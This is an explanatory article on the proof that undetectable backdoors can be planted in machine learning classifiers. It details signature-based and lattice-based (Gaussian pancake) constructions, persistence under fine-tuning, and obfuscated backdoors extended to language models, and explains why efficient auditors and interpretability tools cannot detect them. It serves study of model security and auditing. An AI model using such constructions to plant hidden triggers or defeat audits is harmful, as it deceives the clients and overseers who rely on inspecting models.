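# Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's proof that machine learning backdoors can be undetectable

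## What is an undetectable backdoor, and how can any classifier be given one?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering the input. Researchers had been building such backdoors, and tools for finding them, for some years before anyone defined what it would mean for one to be undetectable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (FOCS 2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir gave precise definitions and proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, undetectable backdoors exist for classifiers, which are models that assign each input to a category.

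Their example is a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a company called Snoogle. The classifier decides whether to approve a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Before using it, the bank can measure its accuracy on held-out data, meaning applications not used in training. Even if the classifier is accurate, Snoogle may have built in a way to turn any refusal into an approval, for example by changing the last few bits of the requested amount. It could then sell that adjustment to customers.

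An accuracy test estimates an average over typical applicants, so it gives almost no information about inputs they hardly ever produce. If one application in a million triggers some odd behaviour, a test on 10,000 random applications has about a 1% chance of including one, and Snoogle can make the trigger far rarer than that. Once the bank starts using the classifier, these inputs may become more common, because paying customers will submit them on purpose.

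### What "undetectable" means

The definitions start from the honest training algorithm, Train, which is the procedure the client asked for. It takes labelled examples and a security parameter n, and returns a classifier h. In the constructions below, n is the length in bits of a secret or a signature, and a larger n makes the backdoor harder for the auditor to detect.

A backdoor is a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor is a training algorithm that returns a classifier h′ and a backdoor key. Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns a backdoored input x′ that is within a fixed distance of x and that h′ labels the opposite way from x. For models that output a number between −1 and 1 instead of a label, Activate also takes the output the attacker wants.

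Nothing so far keeps the backdoor secret. Training involves random choices, so Train and Backdoor each produce a distribution of possible classifiers. An auditor is any algorithm that examines a classifier and guesses whether Train or Backdoor produced it. The auditor's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "backdoored" for classifiers from Backdoor and for classifiers from Train. An auditor that guesses by flipping a coin has an advantage of zero.

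Goldwasser and colleagues consider only efficient auditors, those whose running time is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. Some limit is unavoidable, since an auditor with unlimited time could try every input. They also require the auditor's advantage to be negligible, which means that for large enough n it falls below the inverse of every polynomial, even 1/n¹⁰⁰, as 2⁻ⁿ does. The standard is this strict because an auditor can repeat a weak test on fresh samples. Polynomially many repetitions turn an advantage of 1/n¹⁰⁰ into near-certainty but leave a negligible advantage negligible.

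Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable when no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible advantage in telling them apart. A backdoor is undetectable when the outputs of Train and Backdoor are indistinguishable in this sense. The backdoored classifier must therefore be about as accurate as the honest one, because otherwise an algorithm could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. The definition describes what happens as n grows and does not by itself specify how large n has to be in practice.

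A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient auditor can detect it by choosing inputs and observing the model's outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger: an efficient auditor fails even with the model's full description, including every weight. The paper also defines a weaker notion than either, for an auditor who learns only averages such as the overall error rate, as the bank does when it tests on held-out data. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* matches the black-box notion to a company without expertise, which accepts whatever network comes back and tries it out. It matches the white-box notion to a company that lacks only computing power, which will specify the architecture and training procedure and inspect the result closely.

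Backdoored inputs resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Adversarial examples exist in ordinary models without anyone planting them, and anyone can search for them, whereas making a backdoored input requires the key. An attacker can also plant a backdoor even when the honest training algorithm is guaranteed to produce models free of adversarial examples, which is a problem for robustness certificates. Goldwasser and colleagues add that a backdoor can work with a far smaller change to the input, roughly d^ε for an input with d coordinates, where ε is a small constant, compared with roughly √d for naturally occurring adversarial examples. This comparison describes growth with d and may not hold at realistic sizes. For a million coordinates, √d is 1,000, but the worked example below changes up to 2,049 of them.

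Snoogle would also worry that customers might learn the trick from the altered applications they buy. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing backdoored inputs does not help someone who lacks the key make new ones. Formally, consider an observer who has the classifier and can request backdoored versions of any inputs she likes. Her chance of producing a new pair of nearby inputs with different labels must be at most negligibly better than that of someone who has only the classifier. Reusing the backdoored inputs she received does not count. The definition has to compare the two chances because the classifier may also have ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone might find without the key.

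### A warm-up with a checksum

The simplest construction in the paper uses no cryptography and starts with any neural network N whose inputs have d coordinates. The attacker splits the coordinates into n groups of nearly equal size and draws a secret string v of n random bits. Each group's parity is whether the number of its coordinates that are zero or positive is odd or even. An input passes the checksum if all n parities match the bits of v.

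The attacker builds a network N′ that runs both N and the checksum. If an input fails the checksum, N′ returns N's output, and if it passes, N′ returns the sign of one input coordinate that the attacker chose beforehand. Networks of simple threshold units can compute any Boolean function, so a neural network can do all of this.

To activate the backdoor, an attacker first sets the sign of the chosen coordinate to the answer they want. Then, in each group where the parity is wrong, they flip the sign of one other coordinate. This changes at most n + 1 signs and leaves every magnitude unchanged.

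Suppose the input has 1,000,000 coordinates and n is 2,048, so each group holds about 488 coordinates. At most 2,049 coordinates change, about 0.2% of the total. The average is closer to half that, because a parity is already right half the time. An unprepared input passes by chance with probability 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸, or roughly one in 10⁶¹⁶. The change may still be visible, since a coordinate at 0.9 jumps to −0.9. Goldwasser and colleagues note that no coordinate can move very far when the inputs are bounded, but the method mainly limits how many coordinates change.

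This backdoor is already black-box undetectable, and the proof needs no unproved assumption. Until an auditor finds an input that passes, every answer it receives is the one N would have given, so the answers contain no clue about v. The probability that any of a trillion queries finds such an input is at most 10¹² × 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸, however the auditor chooses them and however much computing it does in between.

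The checksum backdoor's weaknesses are that it is visible in the network and replicable. Anyone who reads the network can see the checksum, copy out v and start using the backdoor. They may not even need to read the network, because all backdoored inputs satisfy the same n parity conditions, and an observer who collects enough of these inputs can solve for the conditions.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

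A digital signature scheme closes that gap. It has a secret signing key, whose holder can sign any message, and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check a signature. In a strongly unforgeable scheme, no efficient forger can produce a new valid pair of message and signature, except with negligible probability, even after seeing signatures on many messages of the forger's choosing. A new signature on a message that was already signed also counts as a forgery.

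By Theorem 5.4 of the paper, if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, then every training procedure has a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. To build it, the attacker trains an honest model h and generates a pair of keys for the signature scheme. Each input is a string of bits with three parts (w, y, σ), where σ is n bits, the length of a signature, y is a single bit, and w is the rest. The backdoored model h′ checks whether σ is a valid signature of the message (w, y). If it is, h′ outputs +1 or −1 according to y; otherwise, it outputs whatever h would.

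The backdoor key is the signing key. Activate leaves w unchanged, sets y to the desired answer, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. As with the checksum, at most n + 1 coordinates change.

The proof of undetectability starts from the fact that the models h and h′ can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An auditor who never submits such an input gets identical answers from both and cannot tell them apart. Suppose some efficient auditor does submit one with more than negligible probability. Then a forger without the signing key could train h, build h′ from the public verification key, run the auditor on h′, and check its queries for a valid signature. This would produce forgeries with more than negligible probability, which contradicts the security of the signature scheme.

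The argument yields more than black-box undetectability. Finding an input on which the two models disagree is as hard as forging a signature even for an auditor who has the full description of h′, because signatures are secure against forgers who have the verification key. With the checksum, by contrast, anyone who could read the network could use the backdoor.

Non-replicability follows in a similar way. An observer who has bought many backdoored inputs holds many signed messages, but by strong unforgeability these do not help her sign another. If she nevertheless produces a new pair of nearby inputs with different labels, then except with negligible probability neither input contains a new valid signature, and the pair is an ordinary adversarial example. Someone with only the classifier could also have found it by generating a key pair, swapping his verification key into the model, and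 running her procedure while answering her requests for backdoored inputs himself. The resulting pair does not depend on the planted mechanism, so it works on the original model too.

The construction requires an input longer than the signature. A 2,048-bit signature takes up 256 bytes, which fits easily in an image but not in a loan application with five short fields. The bank example is therefore better read as an illustration of the threat than as an instance of the theorem.

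### Why one-way functions are enough

Signature schemes can be built on a very weak assumption, that one-way functions exist. A one-way function f is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it on random inputs with more than negligible probability. An early scheme by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport shows how to sign messages using such a function. To sign one bit, the signer first chooses two random secrets, a and b, and publishes f(a) and f(b). The signer then reveals a to sign a 0, or b to sign a 1. Anyone can check the signature by applying f, and forging a signature on the other bit requires inverting f. A longer message needs one pair of secrets for each bit, and each set of secrets can be used for only one message.

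Moni Naor and Moti Yung showed that a certain kind of hash function is enough to extend this to a key that signs any number of messages. Rompel, in *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures*, then built such hash functions from an arbitrary one-way function. *On Constructing Universal One-Way Hash Functions from Arbitrary One-Way Functions* pointed out that for years no complete proof of this last step was in print. It is easier to see why secure signatures require one-way functions. If people could work backwards from a verification key to the random choices that generated it, they could recover the signing key.

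Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call the existence of one-way functions the minimal cryptographic assumption, and nearly all of cryptography would be impossible without it. As the checksum shows, hiding a backdoor from queries does not require this assumption. The proof uses the assumption to establish non-replicability and to guarantee that reading the model does not reveal how to trigger the backdoor.

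Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, the most famous open conjecture in computer science, which says that some problems whose solutions are quick to check cannot be solved quickly. As far as anyone knows, a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that one-way functions exist. In late November 2026 the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. Aaronson (2026) explained in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he had gone from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and back up a point when the two companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, that even a proof that P = NP might not break signatures in practice.

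For an attacker, the choice of signature scheme matters more than these odds. Theorem 5.4 assumes only that a secure scheme exists, but an attacker has to choose a particular one, and if others can forge its signatures, they can find and use the backdoor. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

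### What a reader of the network can see

The theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who inspects the model's internals. In the plain version, h′ is an honestly trained network with a signature checker attached, which honest training would not produce. Kim told Quanta Magazine that the checker might just be a separate piece of code. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build the checker as a constant-depth neural network that runs alongside the original, using only four layers for one lattice-based scheme. They think such a network would look more natural, but could not prove it undetectable. A client who reads the weights may well notice the mechanism and refuse the model, but cannot trigger the backdoor without the signing key. Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights requires a different construction, which tampers with the randomness used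 in training.

### Further training

In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022), Zamir said the danger lies in letting someone else train your network and then "using it as you received it". A client might instead train the network a little further on its own data, hoping to disrupt any backdoor. The usual method is gradient descent. For each weight, this computes the derivative, or how a tiny change in that weight alone would affect the loss (a measure of error), and moves the weight in the direction that reduces the loss. A weight with a derivative of zero does not change.

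Signature backdoors tend to survive further training on the client's data. The client has no valid signatures, so the checker rejects every input in that data. If the checker ends in a suitable unit, such as one that outputs zero for all negative values, small changes to the checker's weights have no effect on the output. The derivatives for those weights are zero, so training leaves them unchanged while it adjusts the rest of the network as usual.

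Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent for a given loss if the gradient of that loss is zero at the network's current weights. Their more general result, Theorem 5.7, states that any network N can be turned, in linear time, into a network N′ that computes the same function and is persistent for every loss. N′ has one more layer than N and a size proportional to N's. It runs three copies of N side by side and outputs the majority vote. Changing one weight in one copy can alter at most that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The voting unit's threshold is 3/2, but any value between 0 and 3 gives the same result when the copies agree, so a small change to the voting unit has no effect either. Every derivative is therefore zero, and gradient descent never changes the weights.

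This is a poor disguise, since a client who tries to fine-tune such a network will see that nothing in it changes. The proof also relies on a voting unit with a hard threshold, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere in any case. It assumes that the loss depends only on the network's outputs, which excludes weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks the weights directly. The larger limit is that the definition covers only gradient steps. A derivative measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, and the majority vote protects only against changes of that kind. Someone who adds noise to all the weights at once, deletes some of them, or retrains whole layers from scratch can disturb two or three copies together, and the theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor survives.

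## How can a backdoor stay hidden from someone who can read every weight?

A backdoor can stay hidden from someone who reads every weight only if honest training could plausibly have produced those weights. This rules out an added part like the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues meet this requirement for a family of models in which most of the weights are already random numbers. Their attacker replaces those numbers with others that look just as random but contain a secret pattern.

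### Learning with random features

In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed random Fourier features, a way to learn complicated functions with little computation. The model is a neural network with one hidden layer. Given an input x with d coordinates, it computes m features of the form cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)), where ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product of g and x, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Each feature has its own weight vector g, whose d entries come from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and its own offset b, a random number between 0 and 1.

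Training leaves all of these numbers alone. It only fits one output weight wᵢ for each feature, which gives the classifier

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where sgn gives +1 for a positive sum and −1 for a negative one. Fitting the output weights is much easier than training a whole network. With enough features, the result performs about as well as a Gaussian kernel method, which labels an input by comparing it with the training examples and giving nearby ones more weight.

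The attacker runs this procedure on the client's own data and changes only how the vectors g are drawn. Even if the client demanded a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the backdoored model would pass unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

### Gaussian pancakes

The backdoor key is a vector s. The attacker draws s, then draws each weight vector g so that ⟨g, s⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as −2.5, 0.5 or 3.5. Without the backdoor, ⟨g, s⟩ could take any value. The attacker's weight vectors therefore lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to s, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes".

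It comes from the Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) problem, which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of standard normal numbers. The solver has to tell whether every z is an unrelated random number between 0 and 1, or every z is the fractional part of ⟨y, s⟩ plus a small error, for some secret vector s. Anyone who knows s can make pancakes by generating pairs of the second kind and keeping only the vectors y whose z is close to 1/2.

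The layers are hard to find because they are close together. In 100 dimensions the construction uses a key of length 20, which puts the layers 1/20 apart. About 40 of them fit within one standard deviation either side of the mean, so the distribution keeps its overall bell shape. The mean and variance along s are almost exactly those of an honest draw, so spectral tests, which look for directions with unusual variance, don't detect it. The distribution is exactly normal at right angles to s. The layers blur together even in a direction only three degrees from s, and an auditor guessing directions in 100-dimensional space has almost no chance of getting that close.

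The attacker keeps the change to the input small by planting the pancakes in a small random subset of the coordinates and drawing the others from an ordinary normal distribution. For any constant c, this gives a key with d^(1/c) nonzero entries and length 2d^(1/2c). For an input with a million coordinates and c = 3, the key has 100 nonzero entries and length 20. A larger c makes the change smaller, but the security proof then rests on a problem in fewer dimensions, and a hundred is already small for lattice cryptography.

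### Why adding the key flips the answer

To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds s to the input. Since ⟨g, x + s⟩ = ⟨g, x⟩ + ⟨g, s⟩, this shifts the angle inside each cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign.

If ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1, the feature's value is cos(0.2π), or 0.81. If ⟨g, s⟩ is 3.5, adding the key s to x changes 0.1 to 3.6, and the feature becomes cos(7.2π), or −0.81. The inner product doesn't have to be exactly 3.5. At 3.501, the feature would be −0.805 instead of −0.809.

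Every feature changes sign this way, so the sum does too, whatever the output weights are. The attacker doesn't need to control the training data or how the output layer is fitted, so the backdoor works even if the client insists on a fitting method that makes linear models provably robust. But the backdoor always reverses the model's answer, so adding the key to a loan application the bank would have approved gets it refused.

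The small errors could matter if the original sum was already close to zero. If each inner product is within d^(−r) of a half-integer, the errors shift the sum by at most roughly √m · d^(−r). Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the sum's magnitude is always at least some inverse polynomial in m, so the attacker can choose r large enough for the flip always to succeed. If only some inputs satisfy this assumption, the guarantee covers only those inputs. For the rest, the paper suggests standard methods for finding adversarial examples, which work well near a decision boundary.

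### Why an efficient auditor cannot tell

By Theorem 6.3 of the paper, this backdoor is white-box undetectable if certain lattice problems are hard. Suppose an efficient auditor could tell backdoored models from honest ones. Someone who has m vectors and wants to know whether they are ordinary normal vectors or pancakes could use them as the first layer of a model, draw the offsets, fit the output weights to some training data and show the auditor the result. She has then run exactly the honest training algorithm if her vectors are normal, or the attacker's if they are pancakes. She can therefore use the auditor's verdict to tell which kind of vectors she has, with the same advantage over guessing as the auditor.

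Any auditor that could detect the backdoor efficiently could therefore be used to recognise Gaussian pancakes efficiently, and so to solve CLWE. The argument still holds if the auditor sees the training data and the random draws as well as the weights.

The final step connects CLWE to lattices, which are regular grids of points made by adding whole-number multiples of a few basis vectors. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would yield efficient quantum algorithms for two lattice problems, and that these would work on every lattice, including the hardest. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether a lattice's shortest nonzero vector is shorter than a given length or longer than it by at least some polynomial factor. SIVP is the problem of finding a full set of independent lattice vectors whose lengths are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible. Theorem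 6.3 assumes that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve both problems.

Other evidence that CLWE is hard does not depend on lattices. Before anyone had linked the two, researchers had shown that algorithms relying only on averages over the data need more than polynomial effort to solve closely related problems.

### A version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The honest algorithm again draws the first-layer weights gᵢ at random, and it fits only a threshold to the data. Given an input x, the resulting network averages the values max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩) and answers +1 if the average exceeds the threshold.

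This time the attacker draws weight vectors with slightly too much variance, 1 + θ instead of 1, in one secret direction with few nonzero coordinates. Detecting such a direction is a form of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Adding a multiple of the secret direction to an input makes the values ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ more spread out. Since a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, the average rises and can pass the threshold. The backdoor can only change the output to +1.

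The hardness of sparse PCA rests on the planted clique conjecture. A random graph connects each pair of n points with probability 1/2. In such a graph with a million points, the largest clique, meaning a group in which every pair is connected, will almost certainly have fewer than 40 members. Someone could then plant a clique by secretly picking k points and connecting them all to one another. Under the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of graph apart when k is well below √n, which is 1,000 here. An exhaustive search over small groups can tell them apart in time around n^(log n), so the conjecture offers no protection against an auditor with that much time.

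In this version the key gives its holder little power, because anyone can raise the network's average by making the input longer. An honest network's average is close to the input's length divided by √(2π), or about 0.4 for an input of length 1. With θ = 1, adding twice the secret direction to that input raises the average to about 1.2. Tripling the input also raises it to about 1.2, with a change of the same length. The key holder's only advantage is being able to change far fewer coordinates.

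### Whether the assumptions still hold

*Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) threatened confidence in the hardness of lattice problems. It announced efficient quantum algorithms for solving GapSVP and SIVP on all lattices to within a factor of about n^4.5 of the optimum. Eight days later, Chen reported an error that he could not fix (Schneier on Security, *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, 2024).

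AI systems have since found weaknesses in some lattice schemes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a lattice-based candidate for a US signature standard. The attack still takes exponential time and exploits a symmetry particular to HAWK.

A more general result followed in November, when Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. Most of the new post-quantum standards use structured lattices because their extra algebraic properties make cryptography faster. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, about n^(log n), which is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that it beats older attacks only at sizes far larger than those in use. CIRG,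 a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for their security.

Theorem 6.3 depends on unstructured lattices. It assumes that no efficient algorithm works for all lattices, and an algorithm that needs special structure does not contradict that assumption. The same applies to another set of attacks that CIRG mentions. They run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but they also target structured lattices.

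In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they found in internet cryptography are unrelated to the lattice papers, and that the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics. So the companies do not claim to have weakened lattice problems. Outsiders cannot check the statement because the companies are withholding their methods.

If someone found an efficient quantum algorithm for all lattices, the original proof would no longer guarantee anything, although an auditor would still have to turn that algorithm into a test for backdoors. Some of the guarantee might still survive. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, cite a later proof that CLWE is at least as hard as the original Learning With Errors problem, using a reduction that needs no quantum computer. If Learning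 With Errors remains hard for ordinary computers, auditors who use ordinary computers still cannot detect the backdoor.

Progress on lattices does not directly affect the planted clique conjecture. The conjecture remains unproved, since a proof would also establish P ≠ NP. Researchers still base backdoors on sparse PCA, including one from 2026 for pre-trained image classifiers that Bogdanov and colleagues cite.

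### Limits of the theorem

Both constructions use a network with one hidden layer, and training does not change that layer's random initial weights. Most neural networks have many layers, and training adjusts their random initial weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

Training might break the backdoor by changing ⟨g, s⟩. If this value shifts by 0.25, adding the key no longer reverses that feature. With a key of length 20, this happens when g moves by just 0.0125 in the direction of s, though g has a length of about 1,000 for a million coordinates. Movement at right angles to s does no harm, however, and there is no obvious reason why training on clean data would move g along the secret direction s in particular. The theorem does not settle whether the backdoor would survive.

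Anyone who sees an input both before and after the attacker alters it can also steal the key, s, by subtracting one from the other. A customer who buys one altered loan application could then alter any other. The client could recover s in the same way and use it to check the model for the backdoor, because ⟨g, s⟩ would be close to a half-integer for every weight vector g. In an honestly trained model, only about 2% of these values would fall within 0.01 of a half-integer. Collins and colleagues add that repeated use of the same change might leave a pattern in the client's records of inputs, even though nothing in the model reveals the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and, like the signature backdoor, non-replicable.

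The inputs must also be numbers that can be changed and still be plausible. In the example above, the key shifts 100 coordinates by about 2 each. Whether anyone would notice depends on what those coordinates represent. Such a shift would make little sense for a postcode or a yes-or-no answer.

Collins and colleagues built the random Fourier feature backdoor with ordinary scientific software, and standard statistical tests did not distinguish their backdoored models from clean ones. This confirms that the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence of undetectability, because their models were small and they do not claim that CLWE is hard at those sizes. They also did not test further training, or auditors who choose each query based on earlier answers.

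### How much power the key confers

Goldwasser and colleagues give a distance of √d for natural adversarial examples and d^ε for their own. The √d comes from a general result that a random point in d dimensions is very likely to lie within about √d of any non-trivial classifier's decision boundary. This is an upper limit, and a particular classifier's boundary may be much closer.

For random Fourier features, the key to the CLWE backdoor apparently gives no advantage in finding adversarial examples. Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the key holder's adversarial examples with the best that an efficient attacker could find without the key. A strength above 1 means that the key gives an advantage. They report that the CLWE backdoor's strength is below 1, so an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the person who planted it. They credit this observation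 to the cryptographers Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, and do not give a derivation.

A rough calculation supports this. Pick any 100 coordinates of an input and add random noise with a total length of about 1. Each ⟨g, x⟩ moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, which is a full turn of the cosine. Averaged over many such changes, a typical feature shrinks to less than a millionth of its original value, because its positive and negative values cancel. The classifier's sum must therefore change sign often. Someone who can run the model should then be able to try a few random changes and keep one that flips the label. That change would be about a twentieth as long as the key and would affect no more coordinates than the key does.

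The objection doesn't affect undetectability, because Theorem 6.3 compares the attacker's training with honest training and doesn't cover how useful the key is. But it does mean the attacker gains less, since outsiders could have manipulated a classifier from an honest Snoogle just as easily. The key is still convenient because one fixed change works on every input that satisfies the margin assumption, without running the model or searching.

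The objection also makes this construction a weaker argument against robustness certificates, because the honest model was never robust to changes of this size. The signature backdoor supports that argument better, because when the honest model has no adversarial examples, only the holder of the signing key can produce them for the backdoored model. Bogdanov and colleagues have since built a different kind of white-box backdoor for deep networks, with a strength provably far above 1.

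## What does the result mean for auditing and interpreting models?

The theorems are narrower than the conclusion Goldwasser and colleagues draw from them, that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". For certain training algorithms, there is a backdoor that defeats every efficient auditor, but auditors may still find many other backdoors. The theorem based on digital signatures covers every training algorithm, but only against auditors who query the model. The theorem about auditors who read the weights covers random-feature models with one hidden layer.

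Backdoors can't be undetectable for every training algorithm if the auditor can read the weights. Some algorithms make no random choices and always return the same weights for the same data, so an auditor with the data can rerun the training and compare. The paper's practical advice still applies despite this limit. Anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor, unless they can rule out that the trainer used a construction of this kind.

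### What a clean verdict is worth

The definition counts any efficient algorithm as an auditor, including tools that nobody has invented yet. Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes its answers. Any of their tools that runs in polynomial time on the weights and returns a verdict is an auditor, and so is any combination of such tools. If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, these auditors will return "clean" almost exactly as often for backdoored models as for honestly trained ones, so their verdicts are no evidence of whether a model has the backdoor.

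Suppose a client thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor, and uses a scanner that catches 90% of ordinary backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Of 100,000 such models, 1,000 have a backdoor and 99,000 are clean. The scanner passes 94,050 of the clean models. If the backdoors are ordinary, it also passes 100 of the models that have one, so the chance that a model has a backdoor after passing is about 0.1%. If the backdoors are undetectable, the scanner flags those models at the same 5% rate as clean ones and passes 950 of them, so the chance is still 1%.

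A real client doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect. If half of the 1,000 backdoors are undetectable, a pass lowers the risk to about 0.56%, and nine out of ten of the missed backdoors are undetectable. Even a perfect scanner for ordinary backdoors would leave a risk of about 0.5%.

Better explanations of the model would not help an auditor detect the random Fourier feature backdoor. The auditor already understands how such a model works, and the backdoor adds no new component to explain, only a hidden pattern in the weights.

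### Robustness certificates

A robustness certificate guarantees that no small change to an input will change a model's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to such certificates. They suppose that a training algorithm produces only perfectly robust models, which have no adversarial examples within a given distance, and that it has an undetectable backdoor that works within the same distance. Every input to the backdoored model has an adversarial example, because the key holder can make one. Yet no efficient algorithm can tell this model from a perfectly robust one.

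An efficient certifier must therefore accept honest and backdoored models about equally often. If it accepts most honest models, it also falsely certifies most backdoored ones, and to avoid false certificates entirely it has to reject almost every honest model, even though all of them are robust.

The second supposition is the doubtful one. Goldwasser and colleagues say the reasoning extends to any robust training algorithm anyone might develop, but it requires an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm. The signature backdoor meets that requirement only against certifiers that cannot read the weights. The random Fourier feature backdoor is undetectable even to certifiers that can read them, but in that construction even the honestly trained models are not robust.

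### Attacks and faults outside the theorems

The theorems show that a malicious trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor. They do not show that any real model contains one, or that faults arising in ordinary training are hidden. The attacker in the proofs designs the backdoored model to look like an honestly trained one. Nobody does this when a model acquires a fault from its data, so the fault may leave obvious signs. The formal definition counts any model produced by the honest training algorithm as clean, whatever its faults.

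The white-box theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data, because its attacker chooses the random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues think this data poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral methods already catch some of it.

The theorems also do not guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden while someone is using it, because the auditor in the definition of undetectability never sees a backdoored input. The definition of non-replicability includes an observer who sees backdoored inputs, but it concerns whether she can make new ones, which is harder than recognising them. A bank that found the signature checker in its classifier could run the checker on every incoming application and block those with valid signatures.

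Even the random Fourier feature backdoor may be detectable when someone uses it. In an honestly trained model of this kind, the average product of two inputs' corresponding features is roughly half the value of a Gaussian kernel, which is never negative. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every feature. If an application's average product with a similar training example was 0.3, the altered application's would be about −0.3. A bank could notice this by comparing each application's features with those of its training examples, without knowing the key or seeing the original application.

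### Obfuscated networks

One way to extend the white-box result to deep networks is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Goldwasser and colleagues considered hiding the signature checker this way but judged the guarantee too weak. An obfuscated network would also look nothing like an ordinary trained one.

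Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, got around this by assuming that the company obfuscates every model before releasing it, whether or not it has a backdoor, to protect its trade secrets and training data. The client therefore expects an obfuscated network. They proved that if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, then any training procedure followed by this obfuscation step has a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

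The guarantee does not apply directly, because an honest model and a backdoored one give different outputs on some inputs. The standard solution uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret seed into a longer string that looks random. First, we add a branch to the honest model that runs only if the generator stretches part of the input into a fixed string t. If t is truly random and twice as long as the seed, almost certainly no seed produces it, so the branch never runs. The model's outputs are then unchanged, and obfuscation hides the branch. Next, we replace t with a string that the attacker generated from a seed. No efficient algorithm can detect the swap, but the attacker can now trigger the branch by putting the seed in the input. Since neither change is detectable, the two together are also undetectable.

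For this to work, honest models must contain obfuscated circuits too. Bogdanov and colleagues call such models contrived and far too inefficient to use, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as purely theoretical. A client who wants to interpret a model would not accept an obfuscated one. The result matters more for certificates. If a company trains a perfectly robust model and then obfuscates it, even a certifier that reads the weights cannot tell it from a backdoored one. Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the attack to language models, further assuming that there is a suitable way to hide information in ordinary text.

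### Deep networks without obfuscation

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result without using obfuscation, for deep networks that meet three constraints. The first layer must be a random Gaussian matrix that stays fixed during training and compresses n input coordinates into a smaller number m. The remaining layers can be trained, but together they must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, like the brightness values of pixels.

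The second constraint excludes many familiar designs. An ordinary ReLU maps all negative numbers to zero, which erases the distances between them, so the network has to use a "leaky" version that only scales negative numbers down. Later layers cannot compress their inputs either, but a classifier with ten categories normally reduces its features to ten numbers at the end.

The backdoor key z is a random string of +1s and −1s, with one entry for each input coordinate. The attacker draws each row of the first layer so that its inner product with z is almost zero. Adding z to an input then hardly changes the first layer's output. The later layers cannot amplify the difference much, so the final output hardly changes either.

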